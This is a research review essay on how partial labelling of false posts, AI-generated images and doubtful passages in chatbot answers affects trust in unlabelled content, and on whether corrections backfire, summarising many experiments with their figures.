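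A platform would have to label about 32% of its false posts for the labels to do more good than harm, close to the one-third that Pennycook and colleagues give. Real coverage can be far lower. Mantzarlis found Community Notes on 3% of debunked Instagram posts.

The 32% figure is only an illustration, though, and could be badly wrong. The threshold calculated from the first study's accuracy ratings is 26%, and combining the extreme ends of that study's two confidence intervals gives a range of 8% to 58%.

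The calculation also assumes that an unlabelled post gets the same boost no matter how few posts the platform labels. In the Bayesian model, the boost depends on how many posts readers *think* are checked. Suppose that checkers look at 5% of posts and readers know it. With the earlier values for *p* and *e*, average belief in false posts falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59. If readers instead believe that checkers look at half of all posts, it rises to 0.70. When readers know how much is checked, the model has no break-even point, because any labelling by checkers who are right more often than wrong lowers average belief in false posts. Labels do net harm only when readers overestimate how much is checked. A platform could therefore reduce the harm by telling people how little it checks, which costs much less than checking ten times as many posts.

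Counting posts is also a crude way to measure coverage, because some posts reach far more people than others. Platforms tend to label posts that are already popular, so labels on a small share of false posts may cover a large share of the views that false posts get. Delay lowers coverage, because a false post counts as unlabelled until its label arrives, and until then it benefits from the labels on other posts. Even if every false post got a note, but as late as the notes that Slaughter and colleagues tracked, only about a quarter of the reposts would come after the note appeared, which is below the 32% threshold.

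The threshold also leaves out true posts, which benefit from the spillover. In the second study, people were 3.6 points more willing to share true headlines when some false ones had stamps. On a feed where most posts are true, that gain could matter more than the added sharing of falsehoods. Pennycook and colleagues were particularly concerned about material that falls between true and false, namely slanted reports of real events and conspiracy theories assembled from true facts. Fact-checkers usually label only blatant falsehoods, so this material goes unlabeled and may seem more credible when other posts carry labels.

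### Experiments that found no spillover

Clayton and colleagues also tested whether tags changed ratings of untagged headlines and found no statistically clear effect. On their four-point scale, ratings of untagged false headlines rose by 0.02 when other headlines had "Disputed" tags and by 0.04 when others had "Rated false" tags. Ratings of true headlines rose by 0.06 and 0.03, respectively.

This is weak evidence against an implied truth effect. The 0.011 from the first study by Pennycook and colleagues was measured on a four-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It equals about 0.03 points on the original scale, midway between the two estimates for false headlines. The confidence interval for the "Disputed" tag, −0.07 to 0.11, includes both zero and an effect three times as large as the one Pennycook and colleagues found. Clayton and colleagues noted that their study lacked the precision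 to detect an effect of that size.

Corrections from other users also had no detectable effect on false posts left uncorrected. In *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025) studied comments in which ordinary users point out that a post is false. In March 2021 they showed nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false, to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Two of the three groups saw a short comment debunking each of four false posts, and in one of those groups the comments linked to a news organisation's fact-check. Ratings of the two uncorrected false posts rose by 0.04 points on a four-point scale when the comments had no link and fell by 0.06 when they did. Neither change was statistically significant, and ratings of true posts hardly changed.

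The corrections themselves had little effect, between 0.01 and 0.17 points on belief and sharing, depending on the country and the type of comment. A spillover a third as large would be at most about 0.06 points and usually much less, so this study could easily have missed one. There is also reason to expect a smaller spillover from comments than from official labels, because readers can take a professional label as a sign that somebody is reviewing posts in general. Few readers would conclude from one user's objection to one post that the posts without comments had been checked, so *c* in the model would be close to zero. The result from Altay and colleagues is therefore compatible with an implied truth effect for fact-check labels.

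### Labels on AI-generated images

Platforms now also label images made with AI, and some governments require it. Koltermann (2026), in *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*, wrote that the EU's AI Act would require platforms to label certain AI-generated images from August 2026. These labels describe how an image was made, not whether the claim that goes with it is true. An image's origin is often a poor guide to the claim's accuracy, because both AI-generated pictures and genuine photographs can accompany true or false stories.

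Readers also treat a label on AI-generated media as a warning about the post's claim. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which every label tested lowered belief in the post's main claims. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "Manipulated" by 0.27. All of the posts were misleading and each participant saw only one, so the experiments could not test how labels affect other images.

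Labelling some images may lead people to take unlabelled ones for real photographs. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised this possibility as the "implied un-manipulated effect". Researchers now usually call it the implied authenticity effect.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, tested whether labelling some images changes how people judge unlabelled ones. In April 2025, they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts each in Instagram's format, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with genuine news photographs. Participants judged whether the event shown had really happened. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Each label lowered an image's perceived authenticity by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among people who saw labels, the perceived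 authenticity of unlabelled images rose by 0.019 (confidence interval 0.006 to 0.031), about a fifth of the direct effect.

That average combines genuine photographs, where extra trust helps, with unlabelled AI images, where it does harm. Trust in genuine photographs rose by 0.024, a statistically clear increase that made participants' judgements more accurate. Trust in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases was not statistically clear either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that their study was too small to resolve it. If the 0.011 were real, the earlier break-even calculation would require labels on only about 11% of AI images. The main result shows that labels raise trust in unlabelled images overall, but not yet that they make people more likely to fall for unlabelled fakes.

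*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a much larger project, also found a spillover in two survey experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. When only some of the AI images had labels, people judged unlabelled content to be more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in labelled posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. Partial labelling can thus mislead people by making unlabelled AI images seem more credible and accurate stories with labelled AI illustrations seem less credible.

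Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues separated these cases more cleanly in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025). The final version appeared as *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026). Their 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU judged 24 posts, six for each combination of a human-made or AI-generated image with a true or false claim. One group saw no labels. A second saw "AI-generated" on every AI image. For a third, two posts in each set of six were mislabeled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one.

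Compared with people who saw no labels, the two groups with labels changed their judgements as follows:

| | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image | Fewer people believed it | Fewer people believed it |
| Human-made image | No clear change | More people believed it |

The labels slightly improved judgements about false claims with AI images, raising the share that were correct from 82.1% to 84.9%. But false claims with real photographs became more convincing. Nearly all of those photographs were correctly unlabelled, though in the third group they occasionally had a warning by mistake. The labels were supposed to help participants tell true claims from false ones, but participants with labels were slightly worse at this overall. Sensitivity (*d*′) fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a barely significant drop.

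An implied truth effect would explain why people believed more false claims with unlabelled photographs. But it should also have made them believe more true claims with those photographs, as it did for headlines, and that did not happen. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that the labels may instead have led people to look for signs of AI and distracted them from older tricks, such as a real picture with a false caption. Distraction fits the results somewhat better, because people who check less carefully would accept more false claims without accepting more true ones. However, a later analysis by the same researchers favours an implied truth effect, because it found that participants who saw labels were generally more willing to call a claim true when it came with a human-made image. We can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

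People in the group with labelling mistakes believed more claims with AI images than people who saw every AI image labelled. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that participants took a missing label as a sign of truth. But a third of the AI images in the group with mistakes had no label to lower belief in them, so belief would have been higher even without any spillover. A better test would compare the unlabelled AI images in that group with the same images in the group that saw no labels at all.

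Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, are the most sceptical about a spillover. In their experiments with political images, labels convinced people that AI had helped make an image, whether or not it had. The labels had no effect on whether people thought the content was true or on how likely they said they were to engage with it. In a follow-up study, they found only limited evidence that labels make later, unlabelled AI images look more human-made. The total effect was close to zero, they argue, because seeing labels led people to infer that unlabelled images were authentic but also made them more suspicious of images in general.

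### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when all the estimates are on the same scale. The table converts the belief and authenticity ratings to a range from 0 to 1.

| Label | Effect on labelled items | Effect on unlabelled items | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Disputed" (Pennycook and colleagues) | −0.032 | +0.011 | Yes |
| "Disputed" (Clayton and colleagues) | −0.080 | +0.007 | No |
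| "Rated false" (Clayton and colleagues) | −0.113 | +0.013 | No |
| User comment (Altay and colleagues) | −0.003 to −0.027 | +0.013 | No |
| User comment with link (Altay and colleagues) | −0.023 to −0.053 | −0.020 | No |
| "AI-generated" or "Misleading" (Pawelczyk and colleagues) | −0.09 | +0.019 | Yes |

The unlabelled items differ somewhat between rows. The figures from Clayton's and Altay's groups are for false items only, while the other two rows combine true with false headlines or real with AI-made images. Even so, five of the six estimates lie between 0.007 and 0.019. A real effect of about 0.01 would produce much the same results, with large or precise studies detecting it and others missing it. Most of the experiments that reported no effect did not rule out a small one.

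Clayton's tags lowered belief in tagged headlines more than twice as much as Pennycook's "Disputed" tag did, but belief in unlabelled headlines changed by a similar amount in both studies. These estimates therefore don't show that a stronger warning necessarily causes a larger spillover, and the popular shorthand that the spillover is "a third of the warning effect" is unreliable for other labels.

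Opposing reactions may account for some of the remaining variation. Before running their experiment, Clayton and colleagues considered that tags might make other stories look accurate by contrast, or might make people more suspicious of all news. Sanderson and colleagues report that both happened with AI images. If so, the stronger reaction would determine whether the net effect is positive or negative, and the two could also cancel out, so a null result would not mean that readers ignore missing labels. But opposing reactions are harder to establish than a net effect, and this explanation could fit almost any result unless researchers specify beforehand when suspicion should be the stronger reaction.

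The results also depend on what researchers ask. Someone may correctly conclude that an unlabelled picture is a photograph and still doubt the caption. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event had happened, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked about the post's claim, and the follow-up by Sanderson and colleagues measured whether people thought a human had made the image. Labels could change one of these judgements without changing the others. Willingness to share is a different measure, and it showed the largest spillover of all in Pennycook's second study, perhaps because sharing also puts a person's reputation at risk.

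The Bayesian model suggests that the most important difference is how much readers think has been checked. Participants in Pennycook's second study were told that 75% of headlines had been fact-checked, and the spillover was much larger than in the first study. This fits the model but does not prove it, because the second study also used a more visible label and measured sharing instead of belief. A cleaner experiment would tell different groups that checkers had examined 5%, 50% or 95% of the posts and keep everything else the same.

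None of these experiments matched the share of posts that carry labels in a real feed. When only false or AI-made items were labeled, they made up between a quarter and a half of what participants saw. Readers who see a label once in several hundred posts would probably assume much less checking, so each label should have a smaller effect on how they judge unlabeled posts. AI-image labels may be an exception, because people tend to think of them as automatic. Many of the 18 people in focus groups run by Höltervennhoff and colleagues assumed that platforms find AI images with detection software, and the researchers suspect that users overestimate how widely platforms use it. When a chatbot marks doubtful passages in its own answers, readers may be even more likely to assume that it checked the rest, because they could reasonably expect a system that can assess one sentence to have assessed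 them all.

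## Marks on doubtful passages within an AI answer

A system that marks doubtful passages has usually scored the whole answer, so readers are usually right to assume that it assessed the unmarked text too. Labels on a social media feed mislead readers who overestimate how much fact-checkers check, whereas the danger with passage marks is that readers overestimate how good the checking is. A score often measures only the model's confidence, which can be high even when the passage is wrong.

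### How a system chooses what to mark

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The detector that needs the least computation reuses these probabilities and marks the tokens with low ones. But a low probability can also mean that the sentence had several good continuations. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901". The date is wrong, since Curie won the physics prize in 1903. But "physicist" also gets a moderate uncertainty score, because other words could have followed "Polish".

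Another method puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness, and looks for disagreement. In a common version, called semantic entropy, software groups the answers by meaning and calculates

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*. If ten answers out of ten give 1903, the entropy is zero. If five give 1903, three give 1901 and two give 1911, it is about 1.5 bits, and the system would mark the date. The drawback is cost, since this takes 10 to 20 times as much computing as writing a single answer.

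A probe is a small neural network that reads a model's internal states, the numbers passed between its layers as it writes, and predicts which parts of the text are unreliable. Zhang and colleagues built a probe called SpanUQ, which picks out individual claims and adds less than 3% to the time an answer takes. They trained it to predict the share of sampled answers that contradicted each claim, counting only the answers that addressed it. SpanUQ therefore estimates this share with a fraction of the computation that sampling requires.

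Finally, a system can use a model to judge the text. The simplest choice is the model that wrote the text, but it can be a poor judge. When Zhang and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-14B judge its own claims, it labeled 93.8% of them "True", so its verdicts were almost useless for finding errors. A second model takes longer to set up but is less likely to make the same mistakes.

### Errors that a model repeats

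Comparing several sampled answers to the same question helps detect guesses, because guesses vary between samples. If the model has learned a falsehood, every sample repeats it, so their agreement doesn't distinguish the falsehood from a fact.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They took a model's preferred answer to a trivia or science question and drew 15 more samples. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 responses meant the same thing. They tested detectors separately on these errors and on errors that varied between samples. The table gives the range of scores across four models and two sets of questions. Each score is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing would score 0.5.

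| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors the model repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| The model's rating of its own answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy, the best of the methods that need no training, was useless for detecting repeated errors. It often scored below 0.5, probably because a repeated error has almost no entropy by definition, while some right answers vary a little. The probes performed better, especially with a second model. Different models seem to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one, which is good evidence for using an independent checker.

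The problem does not seem to go away in larger models. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer with size, while repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Tan and colleagues did not test models as strong as the assistants of late 2026, but if the trend continues, a growing share of the remaining errors will be the kind that detectors miss.

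Readers can't easily catch the errors these marks miss. Someone who doubts an unmarked sentence may ask the assistant again, but if the assistant repeats the error, they will get the same answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), however, participants relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanations contained inconsistencies. The paper suggests highlighting such inconsistencies automatically and, where a model is consistently wrong, using other measures such as disclaimers and encouragement to check sources.

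### Twenty claims, four of them false

Suppose an AI answer contains 20 claims, four of them false, and a detector wrongly marks 5% of the true ones. The share of unmarked claims that are true then depends on how many of the false claims the detector catches.

| False claims caught | Claims marked | False claims left unmarked | All unmarked claims | Share of unmarked claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
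| 10% | 1.2 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 19% |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 17.2 | 12% |
| 90% | 4.4 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 3% |

Without marks, 20% of the claims are false. The unmarked text is safer than that in every row, though with the weakest detector the improvement is barely worth having. In general, if *q* is the share of claims that are false, *h* the share of false claims that the detector catches and *f* the share of true claims that it wrongly marks, then

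$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{unmarked}) = \frac{q(1-h)}{q(1-h) + (1-q)(1-f)}$$

This is lower than *q* whenever *h* is greater than *f*, so any detector that is more likely to mark a false claim than a true one justifies a little extra trust in the unmarked claims. The harm comes from too much extra trust. If a detector catches 10% of false claims but a reader thinks it catches 90%, the reader will expect about one unmarked claim in 40 to be false, when nearly one in five is.

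That mistake matters if it changes what the reader checks. A reader who normally checks five of the 20 claims at random, and always recognises a false claim on checking it, finds one of the four false claims on average. If they check only the marked claims instead, they find two with the middle detector, in fewer than three checks, but only 0.4 with the weakest. Checking a quarter of the claims at random finds a quarter of the false ones, so switching to the marked claims finds more only if the detector catches more than a quarter. Any detector helps a reader who would otherwise have checked nothing.

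Real detectors vary about as much as the ones in the table. Zhang and colleagues had people judge 2,000 claims from Qwen3-14B's answers, and 18.6% were false. Setting aside the fifth of claims that SpanUQ rated most doubtful lowered the error rate among the rest to 10.5%. Marking that fifth would put 20 marks on every 100 claims, about ten on false claims and ten on true ones. SpanUQ caught 55% of the false claims and wrongly marked 12% of the true ones. When the same number of claims were marked, token probabilities caught only about 35% of the false ones, and asking the model whether its answer was true caught 28%. Random marking would have caught 20%.

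Marks on true claims can mislead readers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

### What readers do with the marks

Zhang and colleagues warn that someone who sees a partly highlighted answer "may reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked". They consider the danger greatest for errors the model repeats across samples, because SpanUQ was trained on disagreement between samples and these errors produce none. They advise designers to tell users that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness. The warning is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues did not test how readers respond to marks.

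No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether marking doubtful passages in an AI answer changes how much readers believe the errors left unmarked. Such an experiment would show people the same answer with or without marks, leave some errors unmarked, and compare how much each group believed those errors. Several studies come close, but each lacks part of this design.

The closest test of such marks is a shopping experiment by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*. In it, 120 Americans used a search tool built on GPT-3 to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw plain answers. A second saw red highlighting on any measurement whose token probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw green highlighting on the other measurements. In the first two tasks, the tool's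 answers were mostly right and all the groups did well. In the third, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement to which the model had given a low probability. On that task, 26% of the people with plain answers chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red marks and 58% of those who saw red and green.

The marks worked by getting people to check. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, the number who asked a meaningful follow-up question changed as follows:

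| | Task 2, answers mostly right | Task 3, answers often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 2 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Highlighted answers | 5 of 24 | 15 of 31 |

The experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues is the best evidence that passage marks can help, and the benefit was much larger than any that fact-check labels achieved with headlines. However, the researchers made sure the errors fell on measurements that the tool would mark. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a detector works, but not whether people would have overlooked an unmarked error.

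The study suggests that marks cannot reduce checking by much, because people check so little without them. Only 2 of the 19 people given answers without marks followed up when the answer was wrong, even though it gave a large car a suspiciously small cargo space. The risk of less checking is greater for careful readers, such as editors or lawyers, who would otherwise have gone through the whole text.

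*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how marks might narrow such a reader's attention. Its system boxes specific doubtful details in a long answer, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen participants reviewed one answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Of the five checks they could make per answer, they wasted an average of 0.13 on passages without errors when using U-Lens, compared with 1.75 when using the simpler display. They also finished in 22 minutes instead of 29. Their judgements about what they had checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, a difference that could be due to chance.

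Some participants also said they neglected the unmarked text. One had not read it very carefully, and another said of an error in it that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". But a third said they made an extra effort to look for problems outside the boxes when not in a hurry. Thirteen of the 18 said U-Lens drew their attention to details they would normally have taken for granted. As with labels on images, marks may reassure some readers and make others more suspicious.

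These comments are better evidence of what people paid attention to than of what they believed. Someone with only five checks should use them on the most likely errors, and can skip an unmarked sentence without believing it. Mei and colleagues also had no group that read an answer without any marks, and did not report how many unmarked errors people missed.

A study the size of U-Lens or the shopping experiment would also be too small to detect the effect of passage marks on unmarked text if that effect is as small as the one "Disputed" tags had on untagged headlines.

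### Whether marking every phrase would help

In the headline experiments, adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, because a missing stamp then meant only that nobody had checked the headline. The equivalent for a chatbot is to colour the whole answer, with red for doubtful phrases and green for reliable ones.

Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) compared this design with marking only the doubtful parts in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*. They showed 104 employees of a large technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films that was about half wrong, next to a source text that participants were to treat as accurate. Each person saw the plain answer first and then the marked versions. The ratings below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

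| | Trust in the system | Ease of judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No marks | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 4.74 |
| Only doubtful phrases marked | 3.22 | 4.53 |
| Every word coloured | 3.62 | 4.72 |
| Only doubtful words marked | 3.49 | 4.88 |

People liked full colouring best, but the differences in trust and ease between the marked designs were small enough to be due to chance. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) added a second experiment with different scenarios, bringing the total to 208 participants, who again preferred full colouring of phrases.

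The marks increased trust in a system whose answer was half wrong. The increase came from the 87 people who had rated the plain answer's accuracy low or middling, apparently because they gave the system credit for pointing out its errors. The 17 who had thought the answer accurate trusted the system less once they saw the marks. Both reactions make sense if the marks are right, as they were here because the researchers had written the scores by hand. A real detector would have marked some of the false phrases green.

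A fact-checker's "TRUE" stamp means that somebody compared the claim with evidence, whereas a green mark based on token probabilities or repeated samples means only that the model was confident. In the example with 20 claims, the middle detector would colour 17.2 claims green, and two of those would be false. With full colouring, the detector still misses the same errors, and each one now carries an explicit sign of approval. Errors that the model repeats would tend to be among the greenest phrases in the answer.

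An experiment with another kind of highlight shows that a reassuring mark can mislead. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to tag the key facts in a question and then tag the same facts wherever they appeared in the answer. The tags appeared as coloured highlights, so a reader could trace a number in the answer back to the question. The researchers asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, allowing two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

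| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that students accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers that students accepted | 28% | 45% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

With highlights, students worked faster and accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Discernment, the gap between the first two rows, fell from 51 to 39 percentage points. Scores varied widely between students, and by a rough calculation the five-point gain on right answers could be due to chance, while the 17-point loss on wrong ones probably is not. If both figures are accurate, highlights would increase the total number of correct judgements when a model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar argument, since models are usually right. But accepting a wrong answer often does more harm than doubting a right one.

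These highlights marked what came from the question, not what was doubtful, so the study does not show whether red marks make people trust the text around them. It is more relevant to green marks. Students seem to have taken the highlights as support for the whole answer, even though a calculation can use numbers from the question and still be wrong.

The shopping experiment is more encouraging, because people who saw both green and red marks did no worse than those who saw only red. But there, too, the errors that mattered were marked red, so the experiment didn't include the harder test, in which an error that matters is marked green.

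The "TRUE" stamp remedy can still apply to AI answers if the colours show the result of a check against something outside the model. The system needs three states: a source supports the claim, a source contradicts it, or the system found nothing either way. Google's web-search button for Bard worked roughly like this. An uncoloured sentence then has a clear meaning if the interface explains it. A green mark for a supported claim would still be only as reliable as the source and the software that compared it with the answer.

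A developer could also remove doubtful passages instead of marking them. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared highlighting doubtful passages with deleting them or making them vaguer, for example by changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s". Their 148 participants trusted the system more when it deleted the doubtful parts or made them vaguer, and thought the answers were just as good. The added trust was reasonable because human annotators had decided which statements were false. If a system instead used SpanUQ to remove the most doubtful fifth of the claims, about one in ten of the remaining claims would still be false, and readers would see no marks on them.

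## Whether corrections backfire, on feeds and in conversation

Facebook dropped its "disputed" flags partly for fear of entrenching false beliefs, and that fear is still common. *Familiarity backfire effects?* (Nibat, Trendel and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 301 managers and found that 69% had heard that correcting misinformation might backfire. This possibility matters even more for AI assistants than for platforms, because an assistant that corrects a user is telling one person that they are wrong, while a label is addressed to everyone who sees a post. If being corrected usually made people believe the false claim more, the assistant would do better to say nothing.

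### What counts as backfire

Researchers use "backfire" for two effects with different causes. In worldview backfire, a correction threatens a belief tied to someone's politics or identity, and the person defends the belief and ends up holding it more strongly. In familiarity backfire, repeating a myth in order to correct it makes the myth seem truer.

People often confuse backfire effects with the continued influence effect, in which a correction works only partly and people keep using the false claim in their reasoning. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* says that corrections normally reduce misconceptions but seldom remove them.

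Suppose people who have never heard a rumour give it a 30% chance of being true, and people who have heard it give it 60%. If people who hear the rumour and then read a correction give it 40%, the correction has worked, though the rumour still has some influence. The correction would have backfired only if they gave the rumour more than 60%. For people who first hear the rumour from the correction, the baseline is 30%, so even an answer of 35% would count as backfire. Backfire would be a reason not to correct people at all, but continued influence only means that corrections should be better written.

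### Corrections that threaten a worldview

The best-known evidence for worldview backfire comes from a 2010 paper by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. *Processing political misinformation* reports that when they tried in 2005 to correct the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, conservatives came to believe it more. In 2006, the correction moved conservatives toward the accurate view. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war by then, but the 2005 effect may also have been due to chance, since it did not recur.

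Later tests mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, call such effects "quite rare" and cite evidence against them from several teams, including large tests by Wood and Porter (2019) and a 2020 study led by Nyhan himself.

Some researchers tested corrections in situations where backfire seemed especially likely. *Processing political misinformation* reports two experiments in which people's belief in false claims stayed below its starting level after a correction, whatever their politics. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), an experiment with 216 people, warnings from openly partisan fact-checkers reduced belief in political misinformation without backfiring. Another team expected backfire when a politician from the opposing party corrected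 one from the participant's own. Nieman Lab reported that these corrections also worked, but moved the average person's belief by only 3.7 points out of 100. The usual problem with political corrections seems to be that they have very little effect.

The strongest remaining evidence for worldview backfire comes from labels on Donald Trump's tweets. In May 2020, Kreps, Kriner and Christenson asked 1,003 Americans whether fraud was common with mail-in ballots (*When Twitter fact-checks Trump's tweets, it polarizes Americans even more*, 2020). Some first read Trump's claim that it was, some read the claim with Twitter's label, and some also read the full fact-check. Both the label and the fact-check made Democrats less likely to believe the claim and Republicans more likely. However, the study tested only one claim, made by a sitting president, and the label, "Get the facts about mail-in ballots",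 did not say the claim was false. The label's wording cannot explain the effect of the full fact-check, which rebutted the claim directly.

Blanchar and Norris tested a label that was closer to a verdict. They showed 1,078 Americans four of Trump's false claims of fraud in the 2020 election, with or without Twitter's "disputed" tag. The tag had no clear overall effect on the 290 Trump voters, but its effect varied with their political knowledge. The most knowledgeable judged the claims about a third of a standard deviation more truthful with the tag than without it, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.069).

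Only about 50 of the Trump voters scored high enough to count as very knowledgeable, and Blanchar and Norris had not predicted that the tag would backfire with them. The researchers are cautious about the backfire finding. They are more confident that the tag did not work on Trump voters, and that it worked less well the more those voters knew.

Another of their results fits poorly with the worldview explanation. If people strengthen a belief to protect their identity, the tag should have backfired most with the Trump voters who were surest of fraud. It had no effect on them, but it backfired with those who had initially doubted that there was much fraud, and this result remained significant after correction (*p* = 0.024). Perhaps the people who were already certain could hardly become more so. Or perhaps the doubters took "disputed" to mean that the question was still open, which made fraud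 seem more plausible. In that case, a clear verdict might have avoided the backfire. Martel and Rand's pooled experiments also count against a general backfire effect, because labels lowered belief even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

### Repeating a myth in order to deny it

People tend to judge a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A correction usually has to repeat the myth, so in principle it could make the myth more believable once readers forget the correction. For years, guides advised educators and journalists to repeat myths as little as possible.

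This advice rested on thin evidence. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, found only one clear demonstration of familiarity backfire, an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts and had a worse opinion of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. Another team later compared ways of correcting flu-vaccine myths, including that flyer, and found that listing myths beside facts worked best and giving only the facts worked worst.

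Ecker and colleagues then made backfire as likely as they could. They chose obscure claims, so that most people would first see them in the correction. Each correction was just the claim with the word "FALSE" and a red cross, because an explanation would have made the correction easier to remember. A week later, participants answered questions that depended on each claim without repeating it. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean their reasoning was closer to the false claims.

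| Experiment | Never saw the claims | Saw only the corrections, a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (371 people) | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 (939 people) | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3 (408 people), with an easy memory task | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, with a hard memory task | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small but statistically significant backfire effect. It did not appear when the researchers asked people directly whether they believed the claims, and it disappeared in the larger second experiment. In the third, corrections reduced false reasoning unless people had to memorise complicated dot patterns while reading them, and even then the corrections did no harm. Taken together, the answers were about nine times more likely if corrections did not backfire than if they did.

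Nibat and colleagues measured separately how much repeating a false story raises belief in it and how much a label lowers that belief. In their first study, 466 people saw damaging stories about well-known companies, such as a claim that Procter & Gamble had donated profits to the Church of Satan. They later rated the accuracy of these stories and some new ones on a scale from 1 to 4. Without labels, false stories scored 2.24 if they were new and 2.40 if people had seen them before, so repetition made them more believable. Repeated stories scored 2.22 with a "disputed" label and 1.81 with a "false" label. The "disputed" label only cancelled the effect of repetition, while the effect of the "false" label was several times larger than that of repetition. In five studies with 4,337 people, repetition never raised belief by more than a label lowered it.

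Other studies have reported familiarity backfire, but the finding has not held up well. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated one of these studies, a 2017 experiment on vaccine myths, and did not reproduce the backfire. The new version measured each belief with several questions, because answers to a single question are often unreliable and earlier work had linked such answers to apparent backfire. If people's answers vary randomly from one occasion to the next, some people will seem to believe a myth more after a correction.

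### How quickly corrections fade

Forgetting is a better-documented problem than backfire. In their second experiment, Ecker and colleagues tested some people after a one-minute puzzle and others after a week. Both measures in the table run from 0 to 10.

| What people saw | Reasoning, after a minute | Reasoning, after a week | Belief, after a minute | Belief, after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
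| False claims only | 5.22 | 5.51 | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| False claims, then corrections | 3.49 | 4.98 | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Corrections only | 3.65 | 4.99 | 2.37 | 3.99 |

People who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections scored 5.01 for reasoning and 4.29 for belief. After a week, people who had seen only the corrections reasoned the same way as that group. The corrections still helped people who had also seen the claims, but much less than at first. Compared with seeing the claims alone, seeing both lowered reasoning scores by 1.73 points after a minute and 0.53 after a week, a loss of about 70% of the benefit. For belief, the benefit fell from 1.96 points to 1.24, a loss of a little over a third.

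The two measures may differ because of how the researchers asked the questions. A question about belief repeats the claim, which can remind people that they once saw it marked false. That reminder is missing when the answer depends on the claim but the question doesn't state it. Someone might therefore remember an assistant's correction when the same subject comes up again, but not when making a decision that only depends on the corrected claim.

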